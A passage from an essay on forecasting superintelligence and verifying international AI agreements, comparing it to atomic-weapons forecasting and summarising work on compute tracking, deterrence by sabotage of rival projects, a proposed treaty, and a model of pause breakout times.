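Another difference is that the analysts of 1949 were estimating when a second country would repeat something the United States had already done. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a forecast of the atomic bomb made in the 1930s would be a closer comparison. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic power as "moonshine" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025). Reading that remark prompted Leo Szilard to think of the nuclear chain reaction, and the first bomb exploded 12 years later.

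An agency assessing AI has an easier job judging intent. Analysts studying Iran had to guess whether its leaders wanted a bomb, but several AI companies openly say they want to build superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium because governments can track both and restrict who gets them. They don't use the comparison to estimate when superintelligence will arrive. They also expect rival powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks to dominate through AI. A government that adopted this policy would need to judge how close a rival was to succeeding, and a mistake like the one about Iraq could lead it to attack a data center without good reason.

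*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would restrict some AI research. If the restrictions worked, they would slow the fall in the compute needed for a given capability, which would make the conversion more stable. But the paper acknowledges that it is hard to predict how well verification would work, and that a member country might run a secret project.

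*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between two rival countries. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time its rival has to respond. In one example, the two countries can sustain the pause for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The figures depend on the example, but the model shows why inspectors would have to keep recalculating an AI breakout time even if nobody cheated.
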